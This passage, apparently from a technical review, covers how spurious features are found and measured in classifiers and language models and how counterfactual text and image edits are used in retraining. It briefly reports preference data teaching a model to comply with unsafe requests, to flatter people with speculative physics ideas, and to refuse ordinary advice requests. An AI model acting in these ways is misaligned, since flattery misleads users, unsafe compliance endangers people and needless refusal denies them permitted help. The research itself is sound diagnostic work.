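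3. Give each unit a score of $+1$ if it is active above a small threshold only in the chosen response, $-1$ if only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The average over the units of concept $m$ is $u_{i,m}$.
4. For each group of examples $B_k$, subtract the average outside the group from the average inside it:

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \operatorname{mean}_{i \in B_k}(u_{i,m}) - \operatorname{mean}_{i \notin B_k}(u_{i,m}).$$

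5. Divide the difference by its standard error, which gives Welch's two-sample statistic:

$$t = \frac{\Delta_{k,m}}{\sqrt{v_{\text{in}}/n_{\text{in}} + v_{\text{out}}/n_{\text{out}}}}.$$

Here $v$ is the variance of the scores and $n$ is the number of examples, inside and outside the group. Unlike Student's t-test, Welch's test does not assume that the two variances are equal.

Suppose a concept has an average score of 0.30 across 400 examples about medicine and 0.10 across 3,600 others, with a variance of 0.5 in both. The difference is 0.20, its standard error is about 0.037, and $t$ is about 5.4. The test compares the medical examples with the others because chosen responses may be longer, which makes many units more active in them throughout the data.

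Bhalla and colleagues rank the results by size and keep those that have the same sign in two separate halves of the data. This check is lenient, since a concept with no real effect would pass it half the time. For stronger evidence, they applied the test to Dolci, a widely used public preference dataset, trained Llama-3.1-8B on it, and compared the predicted changes in each concept with the actual changes in the model's responses. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes ($R^2 = 0.9$). They correctly predicted, for example, that the data would teach the model to comply with unsafe requests, as it refused fewer of them after training.

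A second version of the test identifies which concepts people preferred in responses to a given type of prompt. It found narrower problems, such as flattering answers to people with speculative ideas about physics. Its predictions were less accurate ($R^2 = 0.58$), partly because many prompt types made up only about 0.1% of the data. Bhalla and colleagues also test ways to keep a model from learning the concepts they find.

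Sparse autoencoders have done less well at explaining individual responses. Karvonen and colleagues asked an AI agent to predict whether a given prompt edit would change a model's behaviour. Agents with a sparse autoencoder, or either of two other tools for reading a model's internal activity, did no better than an agent that only read the conversation. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. This is consistent with the result on Dolci, where the test averages over many examples and the preference labels show which direction training will push the model.

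*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) compares examples from different classes that a classifier assigns to the same class. It searches the classifier's internal representation for a component that these examples share and that is enough by itself to produce that prediction. This can find features that nobody has named, even patterns in a few pixels. However, to make counterfactual examples, a developer still has to work out what the component corresponds to in the image.

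### Measures of reliance

Once there is a candidate feature, the most direct measure of reliance is the flip rate, the share of predictions that change when someone edits the feature. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) defines it for $N$ inputs as

$$\text{FR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) \neq f(x_i')\big],$$

where $f$ is the model, $x_i'$ is the edited version of $x_i$, and the bracket counts 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they don't. The patch experiment on CIFAR-10 measured a flip rate.

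A model that ignores the edited feature may still have a flip rate above zero. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, language models making decisions about written cases changed about 5% of their answers when only punctuation or a single synonym differed. A flip rate of 6% after swapping a person's name would therefore be weak evidence of reliance on names.

When an edit changes the correct label, the model's prediction should change too. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) pairs harmful examples with minimally edited harmless ones and measures the share of pairs in which the model gets both right. This correct flip rate can't exceed the ordinary flip rate, which counts every pair in which the prediction changes. The difference between the two is the share of pairs in which the prediction changed in the wrong direction.

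The flip rate misses changes that are too small to alter the decision. A classifier whose estimated probability of disease falls from 0.99 to 0.55 after an edit gives the same diagnosis, although it clearly relies on the feature. The average change in score, $s(x_i') - s(x_i)$, captures such changes and also works for reward signals, which produce scores rather than decisions. Increases and decreases can cancel out in the average, so the average absolute change is worth reporting too. When a language model's responses vary from one attempt to the next, the equivalent measure is the change in how often a behaviour occurs. For example, renaming the parameters of `randomNum` lowered Gemma's error rate by 83 percentage points.

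*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) shows how reliance adds to a model's error. Let $h$ be the model's output and $\bar h$ the same output averaged over the values of the spurious feature, with the core features held fixed. If the spurious feature provides no further information about the label $y$ in use once the core features are known, then

$$\mathbb{E}[(h-y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(\bar h-y)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(h-\bar h)^2].$$

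The last term is the part of the error due to reliance. Joshi and He's linear model has weights of 1/3 on both features. If the spurious feature keeps its variance of 2 but loses its connection to the label, the average squared error is 0.78, of which 0.22 comes from reliance. Averaging out the spurious feature would leave 0.56. Retraining reduces the error further, to 0.50, because it sets the weight on the spurious feature to 0 and also increases the weight on the core feature from 1/3 to 1/2.

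Worst-group accuracy requires no edits. The developer divides the test examples into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and reports the lowest group's accuracy. An invented example shows why this can be more informative than average accuracy. A hospital tests two classifiers on 1,000 chest X-rays in which the view usually matches the diagnosis. Classifier A relies heavily on the view, and classifier B ignores it.

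| Diagnosis and view | Images | A correct | B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, AP | 480 | 456 (95%) | 432 (90%) |
| Normal, PA | 480 | 456 (95%) | 432 (90%) |
| Enlarged heart, PA | 20 | 8 (40%) | 18 (90%) |
| Normal, AP | 20 | 8 (40%) | 18 (90%) |
| All images | 1,000 | 928 (92.8%) | 900 (90.0%) |

Classifier A has the higher average accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy is 40%, compared with 90% for B. At a hospital where all four combinations were equally common, A's average would fall to 67.5% and B's would stay at 90%. Suppose only the view were switched in every image, and A handled the edited images like real ones of the same kind. A's accuracy would fall from 95% to 40% on 960 images and rise from 40% to 95% on the other 40, so its flip rate would be at least 55%, compared with zero for B.

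Real models differ almost as much. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models that match images with text. One task was to tell city cars from country cars when both the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, could suggest the wrong answer. Three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on this task.

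Worst-group accuracy is hard to estimate because the relevant groups are often tiny. In the Waterbirds training set, which *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced, only 56 of 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. Delzer and Bender had validation sets with just two examples in each minority group, where accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and they consider this an unreliable basis for choosing between models. A group may also have low accuracy because its examples are difficult for reasons unrelated to the feature.

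The flip rate avoids both problems but depends on the quality of the edits. If switching the view also changed the apparent size of the heart, either change could have caused a different diagnosis.

### Why discovery does not settle whether a feature is spurious

None of these measures shows whether a model is wrong to use a feature. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data for other creatures, it classed raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Filtering out every response containing the word would have removed good answers to questions about frogs and other amphibians, along with any irrelevant metaphors.

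*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression that is only weakly tied to what the text needs to communicate. The review recommends identifying tics by comparing the model's writing with other writing that has a similar purpose and audience. By that standard, "frog" in a biology lesson is unremarkable, while "goblin" in an explanation of a software bug probably isn't, a difference that a total word count doesn't show.

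The parameter names in `randomNum` are a less clear-cut case. Programmers choose names to convey what code does, so a model that ignored them would lose useful information. Gemma erred by giving the names more weight than the formula. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* likewise finds that features whose relation to the label changes in use can carry some information that remains valid. Its argument about error applies only to the information that does not remain valid.

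Whether a feature is spurious can also depend on the prompt. An overall test on preference data might show that people prefer responses containing refusals. That preference is desirable if the requests are dangerous, but a fault if they are ordinary requests for advice. The version of Bhalla and colleagues' test that starts from the prompt can distinguish these cases, but someone still has to decide which requests the model should refuse.

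## How are counterfactual texts written, and do classifiers trained on them generalise better?

Once a developer has chosen a feature to change, someone or something has to write the edited examples. For text, the options are rules that swap words, paid writers, and language models. An invented sentence from a film review, labeled positive, shows how they differ:

> The actor is very good, and he sings on a dark stage.

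### Swapping gendered words by rule

A gender swap is the simplest label-preserving edit. A program looks up each word in a list of pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress", and replaces it with its partner:

> The actress is very good, and she sings on a dark stage.

The copy keeps its positive label without any check. Lu and colleagues added a few rules to keep the copies sensible. Their program doesn't swap gendered words that refer to someone named in the text, since a swap would turn Queen Elizabeth into King Elizabeth. It also uses grammar to decide whether "her" should become "him" or "his".

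Lu and colleagues' results date from 2018, and the models are long obsolete. They measured bias as the average change in a model's score for an occupation when "he" was changed to "she". In two systems that match pronouns with nouns, adding swapped copies reduced this bias by 66% and 68%, while F1 on ordinary test documents changed by 0.2 points or less. In a small language model, bias fell by 46%. The copies doubled the training data, but the extra data alone can hardly explain the drop, because unedited copies would have kept the same association between gender and occupation. They did not test the models on documents from other sources.

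Swapping single words fails in languages with grammatical gender. For example, changing "actor" to "actriz" in the Spanish sentence "El actor es muy bueno y canta en un escenario oscuro" also requires changing "El" to "La" and "bueno" to "buena". But "oscuro" must stay masculine because it describes "escenario" (stage).

Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, handle this in four steps. A program analyses the sentence, changes the gender of one noun, infers which other words must change, and produces their new forms. The third step uses a probability model over the grammatical tags $m$ of all the words:

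$$\Pr(m \mid T, p) \propto \prod_{(i,j,\ell) \in T} \phi_i(m_i)\,\psi(m_i, m_j \mid p_i, p_j, \ell).$$

Here $T$ is the set of grammatical links in the sentence, each joining a word $i$ to a word $j$ by a relation $\ell$, and $p$ gives the parts of speech. The factor $\psi$ is large when the tags of two linked words agree as such words normally do. The factor $\phi_i$ is larger when word $i$ keeps its original tag. "Bueno" changes to agree with the noun it is linked to, while "oscuro" stays the same because it is linked to "escenario".

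The method produced the right form for about 90% of the other words in Spanish test sentences and 87% in Hebrew ones, but it missed about a quarter of the Spanish tags that should have changed. Zmigrod and colleagues then trained language models on Wikipedia text in four languages and compared the probabilities of phrases such as "the good engineer" in the masculine and the feminine. Their edits reduced the gap, measured on a logarithmic scale, by an average factor of 2.5, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. After plain word swapping, the Spanish model gave the ungrammatical "El ingeniera bueno" a higher probability than the correct "El ingeniero bueno".

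### Minimal edits by paid writers

No list of word pairs can reverse the sentiment of a review, because people express opinions in too many ways. Kaushik and colleagues therefore relied on crowd workers, who had to keep each review coherent while changing as little as possible. A worker might turn the example into:

> The actor is very bad, and he sings on a dark stage.

This edit changes the label, though the edits workers actually made were often subtler. They put praise in sarcastic quotation marks, changed star ratings, or wrote that something was "supposed to be" fantastic.

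The researchers gave each rewrite the label the worker had been asked to aim for. They read every rewritten review and rejected about 2% because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. For natural language inference, three other workers checked each pair. The researchers settled disagreements and discarded about 9% of the data.

The study also trained classifiers on an equal number of unedited reviews, which separates the effect of the edits from the effect of having more data. These are the accuracies for BERT:

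| Training reviews | Original film reviews | Rewritten film reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 87.4% | 82.2% | – | – | – |
| 3,400 original | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% | 79.3% | 85.3% |
| 1,700 original, 1,700 rewritten | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 82.9% | 89.4% |

Doubling the training data with ordinary reviews raised the classifier's score on rewritten reviews by 3.9 points, and doubling it with rewritten reviews instead raised the score by a further 9.0. Training on the rewrites lowered the score on original film reviews by 1.7 points. On text from other sources, it raised scores by 3.6 to 5.1 points compared with training on the same amount of unedited data. Four other types of classifier showed the same advantage in 11 of 12 comparisons.

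The results on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp are the best evidence that the edits improved generalisation. The same workers rewrote the training and test reviews under the same instructions, so a classifier may have learned the workers' habits, which would help it on the rewritten test reviews too. BERT could tell originals from rewrites 77% of the time.

For inference, Kaushik and colleagues edited pairs from SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs based on photo captions. BERT trained on 8,300 pairs, most of them edited, scored 67.1% on edited test pairs. It scored 55.4% when trained on 8,300 unedited pairs and 64.3% when trained on 500,000. But on the original test set, BERT scored 4.3 points lower when trained on the edited data than on the same amount of unedited data. Kaushik and colleagues did not test these classifiers on inference data from other sources.

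### The early negative result on inference

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, ran that missing test. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, separately on the same 8,300 augmented pairs, on 8,300 unedited SNLI pairs, and on only the 1,700 original pairs used to write the edits. They tested it on MNLI, an inference dataset with sentences from ten kinds of text.

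Classifiers trained on the edited data did better than those trained on the 1,700 originals, but no better than those trained on the same number of unedited pairs. On one set of challenge examples, they did worse than both. These examples add "and false is not true" to the second sentence, which introduces a negation without changing the meaning. Classifiers often treat negation as a sign of contradiction, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened this association.

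They also found that the edited data was less varied. It contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the unedited set of the same size, because each edit repeats most of its original. They saw no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data if editing a pair takes as long as writing a new one.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported a partly different result in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, using the same human edits and also testing on MNLI. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 67.9% with the originals alone to 71.0% with the edits added, and training on edited data generally gave higher accuracy than training on the same amount of unedited data. Huang and colleagues' comparison is probably more reliable, since it used 20 training runs per dataset and five different samples of unedited pairs. For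 natural language inference, these human edits had at best a modest advantage over ordinary new examples. Fan and colleagues attribute the limited benefit to edits that change only some of the core features.

Fan and colleagues also show how much the quality of the edits matters. On sentiment, RoBERTa averaged 90.3% on three outside review sets when trained on the original reviews alone, and 91.6% with human edits. With edits from two automatic methods published in 2021, it averaged 81.6% and 83.8%.

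### Language models as writers and judges

Huang and colleagues suggested that edits might work better if experts aimed them at particular cues. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) automates this for SNLI, using a statistic instead of experts.

1. Score each two-word phrase $w$ by how strongly it predicts a label $l$:

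$$\text{score}(w,l) = \log \text{count}(w,l) \cdot \log \frac{P(l \mid w)}{P(l)}.$$

Taking the logarithm of the count stops very common phrases such as "in the" from dominating. The top phrase for contradiction is "nobody is", which occurs 1,784 times in the training data, always with that label.

2. Collect training pairs whose second sentence contains one of the highest-scoring phrases.
3. Ask a language model, GPT-5 mini, to change a few words of the first sentence so that a different label applies, leaving the second sentence alone. Entailment ("follows from") and contradiction trade places, and neutral pairs move to one or the other in equal numbers.
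4. Ask two judges, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the change is small, the sentence natural and the requested label correct. Discard the edit unless both approve.
5. Fine-tune a classifier that has already trained on SNLI, using the 14,631 selected pairs, their 14,631 edited partners and 29,262 ordinary pairs. Draw a new sample of ordinary pairs for each epoch, or pass through the data.

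Suppose the second sentence is "Nobody is singing". The actor on the dark stage contradicts it. The language model might rewrite the first sentence as:

> The actor is very good, and he stands silently on a dark stage.

The judges assume that the first sentence describes everything in the scene, so "Nobody is singing" now follows from it. The phrase "nobody is" appears once with each label, so it predicts neither.

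Román Jaimes tested a small classifier, ELECTRA-Small, on the original validation set and on 468 new pairs of original and edited examples. Consistency, the correct flip rate described earlier, is the share of pairs in which the classifier labels both versions correctly.

| Training | Original examples | Original and edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
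| Fine-tuned on selected pairs and edits | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Same, with fresh ordinary pairs each epoch | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

The ordinary pairs recovered most of the accuracy lost on original examples but did not improve consistency. The 17.5-point gain is therefore unlikely to have come from more ordinary data, especially since the classifier had already been trained on about 550,000 ordinary pairs.

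It is less clear how far the gain would carry over to other data, because the edited test examples came from the same pipeline and targeted the same sort of phrases. Edited examples are also never neutral, so neutral examples make up a sixth of the new test set instead of a third. A classifier could improve its score there by choosing "neutral" less often. One of the judges is also the model that wrote the edits, so it may miss its own mistakes. A test on MNLI would have addressed Huang and colleagues' objection more directly.

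Other pipelines use a classifier to check the labels. *Macro* (2026) keeps a rewrite only if a model predicts the requested label for it. This catches failed edits, but a model that relies on a spurious feature may also reject good edits that contradict that feature, which are the most useful ones. Even with this check, rewrites from a directly prompted language model lowered accuracy by 0.8% and 2.2% on two multilingual datasets, while rewrites from a model trained to write better counterfactuals raised it on both.

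### Rebuilding a text from triples

Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *COBA*, respond to the other problem that Huang and colleagues found, the lack of variety. Their method, CoBA, gives up the rule that an edit should change as little as possible. A language model, GPT-4o mini, first breaks a text into triples of subject, predicate and object:

> The actor | is | very good
>
> The actor | sings on | a dark stage

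Five classifiers trained on the original data then each list the five words that most influenced their prediction. CoBA treats words that most of the classifiers list as deciding the label, and words that only a few list as spurious. A developer can add known spurious words by hand. If most classifiers list "good" and only one lists "stage", the language model rewrites the first triple to fit the new label and keeps the second. The program also swaps gendered words, and it shuffles or occasionally drops triples that contain neither kind of word. Finally, the language model turns the triples back into text:

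> The actress who sings on a dark stage is very bad.

The new text receives the label that the language model was asked to produce, and CoBA has no judge to reject texts that don't match their labels. Some mismatches seem likely, because CoBA treats a triple containing both core and spurious words as spurious and leaves it unchanged. If "actor" were on the spurious list, "The actor is very good" would remain in a text labeled negative. The vote may also misidentify core features, because all five classifiers learn from the same data and a majority could rely on a cue as strong as "nobody is". Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not extensively evaluate the accuracy of the triples or the rebuilt texts.

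The table compares CoBA with plain paraphrases by the same language model, which add data without changing any labels. It gives BERT's accuracy on each dataset's ordinary test examples. SST-2 consists of short film reviews and IMDB of long ones.

| Added to the training data | SST-2 | IMDB | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.8% | 91.5% | 86.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrases | 94.2% | 92.2% | 90.3% | 88.7% |
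| Kaushik and colleagues' human edits | – | 93.2% | 88.0% | – |
| CoBA | 94.9% | 95.4% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

Paraphrases account for much of the improvement on three of the four datasets (all but IMDB), and on SNLI they do slightly better than CoBA.

The pattern is similar on shifted data. Jin and colleagues trained a model on IMDB and tested it on SST-2 and Yelp. They reported AUROC, which measures how well a model's scores separate two groups (50% is chance). Without added data, the model scored 63.2% on SST-2 and 61.2% on Yelp. Paraphrases raised the scores to 83.0% and 71.6%, and CoBA raised them to 83.2% and 74.0%. The two groups may not be positive and negative reviews, because some of the figures in the comparison come from a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar texts.

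CoBA's largest gain is on the human-edited film reviews, where BERT's accuracy rose from 52.3% to 87.2%. That 52.3% baseline is suspiciously low, because in Kaushik and colleagues' own experiments BERT scored 88.3% on rewritten reviews after training on 19,000 originals and no rewrites. Adding their 1,700 human rewrites raised its accuracy to 93.9%, with no loss of accuracy on original reviews.

The evidence on gender is more convincing, because paraphrasing is unlikely to balance male and female words. Jin and colleagues further trained BERT on IMDB reviews, with and without CoBA's versions of them. On StereoSet, a test of stereotyped associations where 50 is the ideal score, the model scored 58.6 without CoBA's versions and 51.4 with them.

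A final experiment tested CoBA with parts of the method removed. BERT's accuracy on IMDB was 91.5% with no added data and 95.4% with the full method. Adding reviews rebuilt from unmodified triples gave 94.9%, and shuffling the triples without swapping gendered words gave the highest accuracy, 95.7%. If the unmodified version also kept the original labels, as its description suggests, then 3.4 of the 3.9 points that CoBA gained came from rewording the reviews and only 0.5 from the counterfactual edits.

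## How are counterfactual images made, and what does retraining on them achieve?

Images are harder to edit than text. Swapping gender in a text changes only a few words, but removing a person from a photograph requires deciding which pixels belong to the person and what to replace them with. Some features, such as the view in a chest X-ray, affect nearly every pixel. To make these edits, some methods rely on outlines that people have drawn around objects, others separate foreground from background automatically, and others use a generative model to redraw part or all of the image.

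### Removing and pasting objects

Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) introduced an early method, SPIRE, in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*. A classifier trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects, detected 86.6% of tennis rackets in pictures that also showed a person, but only 41.2% in pictures without one.

SPIRE first measures how much a classifier relies on one object to detect another. For example, it takes pictures with both a racket and a person, covers the person with a grey box, and checks whether the prediction changes. It changed in 63% of them. Plumb and colleagues repeated this for about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 where the prediction changed at least 40% of the time. Not all of these pairs were correlated in the data. The classifier relied on people to detect toothbrushes, even though people appear in 54% of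 pictures with a toothbrush and 54% of all pictures. A developer then decides which patterns are spurious.

To repair the classifier, SPIRE adds edited pictures until the person no longer helps to predict the racket. Plumb and colleagues illustrate this with a set of 200 pictures and compare it with an older method that removes one of the two objects at random:

| Picture contains | Original | After SPIRE | After random removal |
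|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Person only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Neither | 90 | 90 | 110 |

After SPIRE, half of the pictures with a person contain a racket, and so do half of those without a person. After random removal, the shares are 62% and 33%, so a racket is still more likely when a person is present.

The edits can also introduce a new spurious feature. If a developer added only pictures with the person covered, every grey box would appear alongside a racket, and the classifier could learn to use the boxes to predict rackets. SPIRE therefore makes half of its 80 new racket-only pictures by covering people and half by pasting rackets into pictures with neither object. It makes half of the person-only pictures by covering rackets and half by pasting in people, so that grey boxes and pasted objects each appear equally often with and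 without a racket. This doesn't work when the two objects rarely appear together, because balancing the groups then gives every picture with a pasted object a positive label and every picture with a removed object a negative one.

In the full COCO data, only about 3% of pictures contain a racket, and complete balance would require far too many edited pictures. SPIRE instead adds $\delta$ racket-only and $\delta$ person-only pictures, both made from pictures with both objects, where $\delta$ solves

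$$\frac{B}{B+S+\delta} = \frac{R+\delta}{R+\delta+N}.$$

Here $B$ is the number of pictures with both objects, $R$ with only a racket, $S$ with only a person, and $N$ with neither. Suppose $B = 90$, $R = 10$, $S = 410$ and $N = 250$. Rackets then appear in 18% of pictures with a person and 4% of those without. The solution is $\delta = 40$, which makes both shares one in six.

Plumb and colleagues tested the classifiers only on unedited photographs, so recognising editing artefacts could not improve the score. They report average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall.

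| Test | Before | After SPIRE |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, original distribution | 64.1 | 63.7 |
| COCO, spurious objects balanced | 46.2 | 47.3 |
| UnRel, objects in unusual settings | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| Runway or street, original distribution | 95.0 | 92.8 |
| Runway or street, aeroplanes balanced | 48.9 | 83.2 |

The gains on COCO are small, although this test corrected many patterns at once and retrained only the final layer. The gain was much larger on a separate task of telling runways from streets, where the classifier had relied on aeroplanes. Removing an aeroplane doesn't turn a runway into a street, so SPIRE could not avoid linking grey boxes to the label, but the retrained classifier still improved.

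### Swapping backgrounds

Roder and Schweighofer (2026) needed far fewer annotations in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*. For Waterbirds, they divided 287 images into 16-by-16 grids and marked the squares that contained the bird. They trained a small network on these annotations to find the birds in the rest of the training set, and used a second network to fill in the background where the birds had been. During training, the program pastes a random bird onto a random background and keeps the bird's label.

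They trained once on the full dataset and once without the 240 pictures in which bird and background disagree. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Training method | Full dataset | No mismatched pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO (focuses on the worst group) | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR (retrains the last layer on balanced groups) | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Background swapping | over 92.7% | 92.2% |

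When some mismatched pictures are available, DFR performs almost as well as background swapping. Without them, DFR and Group DRO do worse than ordinary training because the data have no overlap, while background swapping loses little accuracy. Generic augmentation doesn't explain the gain, since blending pictures and changing their colours lowered worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9%.

The composite pictures do not have to look realistic. Filling the holes with the picture's average colour instead of using a trained network lowered worst-group accuracy by only about two points. Masking the whole bird matters more. Slightly oversized masks did little harm, but masks that were too small reduced accuracy sharply, probably because they left parts of one kind of bird in backgrounds later used for the other.

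On an artificial set of vehicle pictures, background swapping raised worst-group accuracy from 9.5% to 87.2%, or to 90.1% when it used exact outlines. It did less well on the hardest version of Spawrious, a set of generated dog pictures, where it scored 64.3% compared with 51.3% for ordinary training. CLIP, a general model that matches images with text, scored 79.9% there with no training on the task. But CLIP scored only 31.5% on Waterbirds, so a large general model is not a dependable substitute.

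The method only works for spurious features that lie in the background. It can't separate a person's hair colour from their gender, for example.

### Repainting the object

The opposite approach keeps the background and changes the object, which makes it a label-changing edit. In *DDB* (2025), Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar turn a waterbird on a lake into a landbird on the same lake. A segmentation model finds the bird, and Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, repaints only that area. They train an artificial word to represent the new class, using 20 to 40 pictures of that class, preferably ones with the rarer background.

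Some repainted pictures are failures, so a filter applies two tests based on the original classifier. Its confidence in the old class must fall below its average for that class, and the repainted area must contribute enough to the prediction of the new class. The classifier then trains on the original pictures and the surviving edits. This table again shows worst-group accuracy:

| Task | Ordinary training | Repainting, no filter | Repainting, with filter |
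|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.6% | 91.3% | 93.0% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 42.2% | 81.7% | 85.8% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 67.0% | 80.6% | 81.2% |

On the blond-hair task, average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 87.3%, a large drop if the classifier will be used on the original mix of faces.

The filter has the same weakness as the label check in *Macro*, since a classifier that relies heavily on the background may reject a perfect repaint. The filter still improved the results, probably because so many edits failed outright. It removed 299 of 400 edited dog pictures, many of which showed a tiny dog or none at all.

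Repainting and background swapping score about the same on the full Waterbirds set. But Yazdan Parast and colleagues used group labels to choose their settings and got their best results with examples from the rare groups, so their method is less suited to data without overlap.

### Using the classifier to find its own counterexamples

The methods above need to know in advance which part of the picture matters. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) start from the classifier's behaviour instead. Their method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), has four steps:

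1. Choose a training image and a class other than its own. A diffusion model alters the image, ideally as little as possible, until the classifier predicts that class.
2. A teacher, either a person or another model, compares the two images and judges whether the true class has changed.
3. If it has not, the image is a false counterfactual. Add it to the training data with its original label.
4. Train the classifier on the enlarged dataset and repeat.

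For example, a classifier might have learned to recognise blond hair from data with very few blond men. When the diffusion model alters a picture of a blond woman until the classifier's output changes to "not blond", the result may be a blond man. The teacher labels the new picture "blond" because the hair is still blond, and the picture is added to the training data. Repeating this adds more blond men to the data without anyone having to identify gender as the problem beforehand.

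Validation accuracy can't show when to stop retraining, so Bender and colleagues measure how often the teacher accepts new counterfactuals as real changes of class. A high share means the classifier now changes its prediction mostly in response to relevant features.

CFKD was compared with other corrections on five tasks, each with a label and a spurious feature. In the first, the label was the brightness of a small square and the spurious feature was the brightness of the background. In the other four, the pairs were smiling and a copyright tag, blond hair and gender, tumour tissue and the hospital it came from, and the type of ovarian follicle and its size. The figures are average group accuracies.

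| Task | Original classifier | Random diffusion edits | Group DRO | DFR | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 54.9% | 61.3% | 52.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | 51.3% | 63.1% | 56.3% | 53.0% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | 72.7% | 72.7% | 73.0% | 77.5% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumours | 55.3% | 55.3% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicles | 65.9% | 65.9% | 79.2% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

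CFKD was best on four of the five tasks, though only narrowly ahead of DFR on blond hair. RR-ClArC, which penalises the classifier for responding to an annotated artefact, did better than CFKD on tumours. CFKD also worked when the spurious feature predicted the label perfectly, where neither DFR nor RR-ClArC applies.

The competing methods had perfect group labels, which CFKD did not use. But CFKD also had an advantage, because in most experiments its teacher was a classifier trained on data without the artificial spurious correlation. A developer with such data could train on it directly. A human teacher also improved the classifier on the squares, but less than this ideal teacher did.

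In a control experiment on the squares, the teacher accepted or rejected counterfactuals at random. After one round, the classifier performed at chance because many edited images had entered the training data with wrong labels. The control shows that the teacher's judgements are essential. The random diffusion edits in the table separately test whether extra images help on their own, and they brought no gain on three of the five tasks.

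The choice of image generator matters just as much. With three other generators, accuracy on the tumour task stayed at 55.3% or fell.

Bender and colleagues also argue that CFKD should have a larger advantage over reweighting when there are several spurious features, because it doesn't need to divide the data into groups. Five two-valued features and two classes make 64 groups, so a set of 1,000 images would average fewer than 16 per group, and many groups would be much smaller or empty. The argument is plausible, but each of their experiments tests only one known spurious feature.

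### Faster edits, one concept at a time

The generator in CFKD needs about 50 seconds per image. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) describe a much faster one in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. A pretrained model such as CLIP represents the image as a list of numbers, $z$. A dictionary, which can come from a sparse autoencoder, supplies directions $v_k$ that ideally each correspond to one concept. The edit changes the amount $c_k$ of a single concept to $c_k'$, the highest or lowest value found in a set of real images:

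$$z' = z + (c_k' - c_k)\,v_k.$$

A diffusion model then turns $z'$ back into an image, using a stored code for details such as pose and texture. The method doesn't have to search for an edit step by step, so it produced about 48 images per second on the squares and 14 on faces.

Bender and colleagues measured how much of the gap to 100% average group accuracy retraining closed. Retraining on the faster generator's images closed 77% of the gap on the squares, compared with 91% for the slow one. On blond hair it closed 36%, compared with 23%. On tumours it closed 35%, compared with 22%, but the faster generator's results varied widely between runs and the slow generator had only one run.

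The teacher's work also becomes easier. Every edit along a direction should change the same concept, so a teacher can judge the whole direction from a few pairs of images. Judging whole directions made no real difference on the squares. On blond hair, the share of the gap closed fell from 33% to 21%, because the directions were less clearly separated and a teacher could accept many bad images or discard many good ones with one judgement.

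The same tools can search for unknown spurious features by ranking directions according to how often an edit changes the classifier's answer. Predicting these changes from $z'$ alone is unreliable. In a classifier that distinguished fireboats from lifeboats, one direction appeared to change 309 answers, but Bender and colleagues confirmed only four after generating the images and checking that the intended concept had changed. A direction for water jets, a shortcut they had planted, ranked first with 92 confirmed changes. The teacher marked it and two other directions as spurious, and retraining on all three raised average group accuracy from 95.5% to 98.1%. This is some evidence that the approach can handle several features at once, although only the water jet was known to be spurious beforehand.

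A classifier for freight and passenger cars relied on rail tracks, a reliance no one had reported before. Retraining raised its average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. This is weak evidence of a repair, because the test set had only 28 freight cars and 17 passenger cars with tracks. A single image in the larger of these groups changes the average by 0.9 points.

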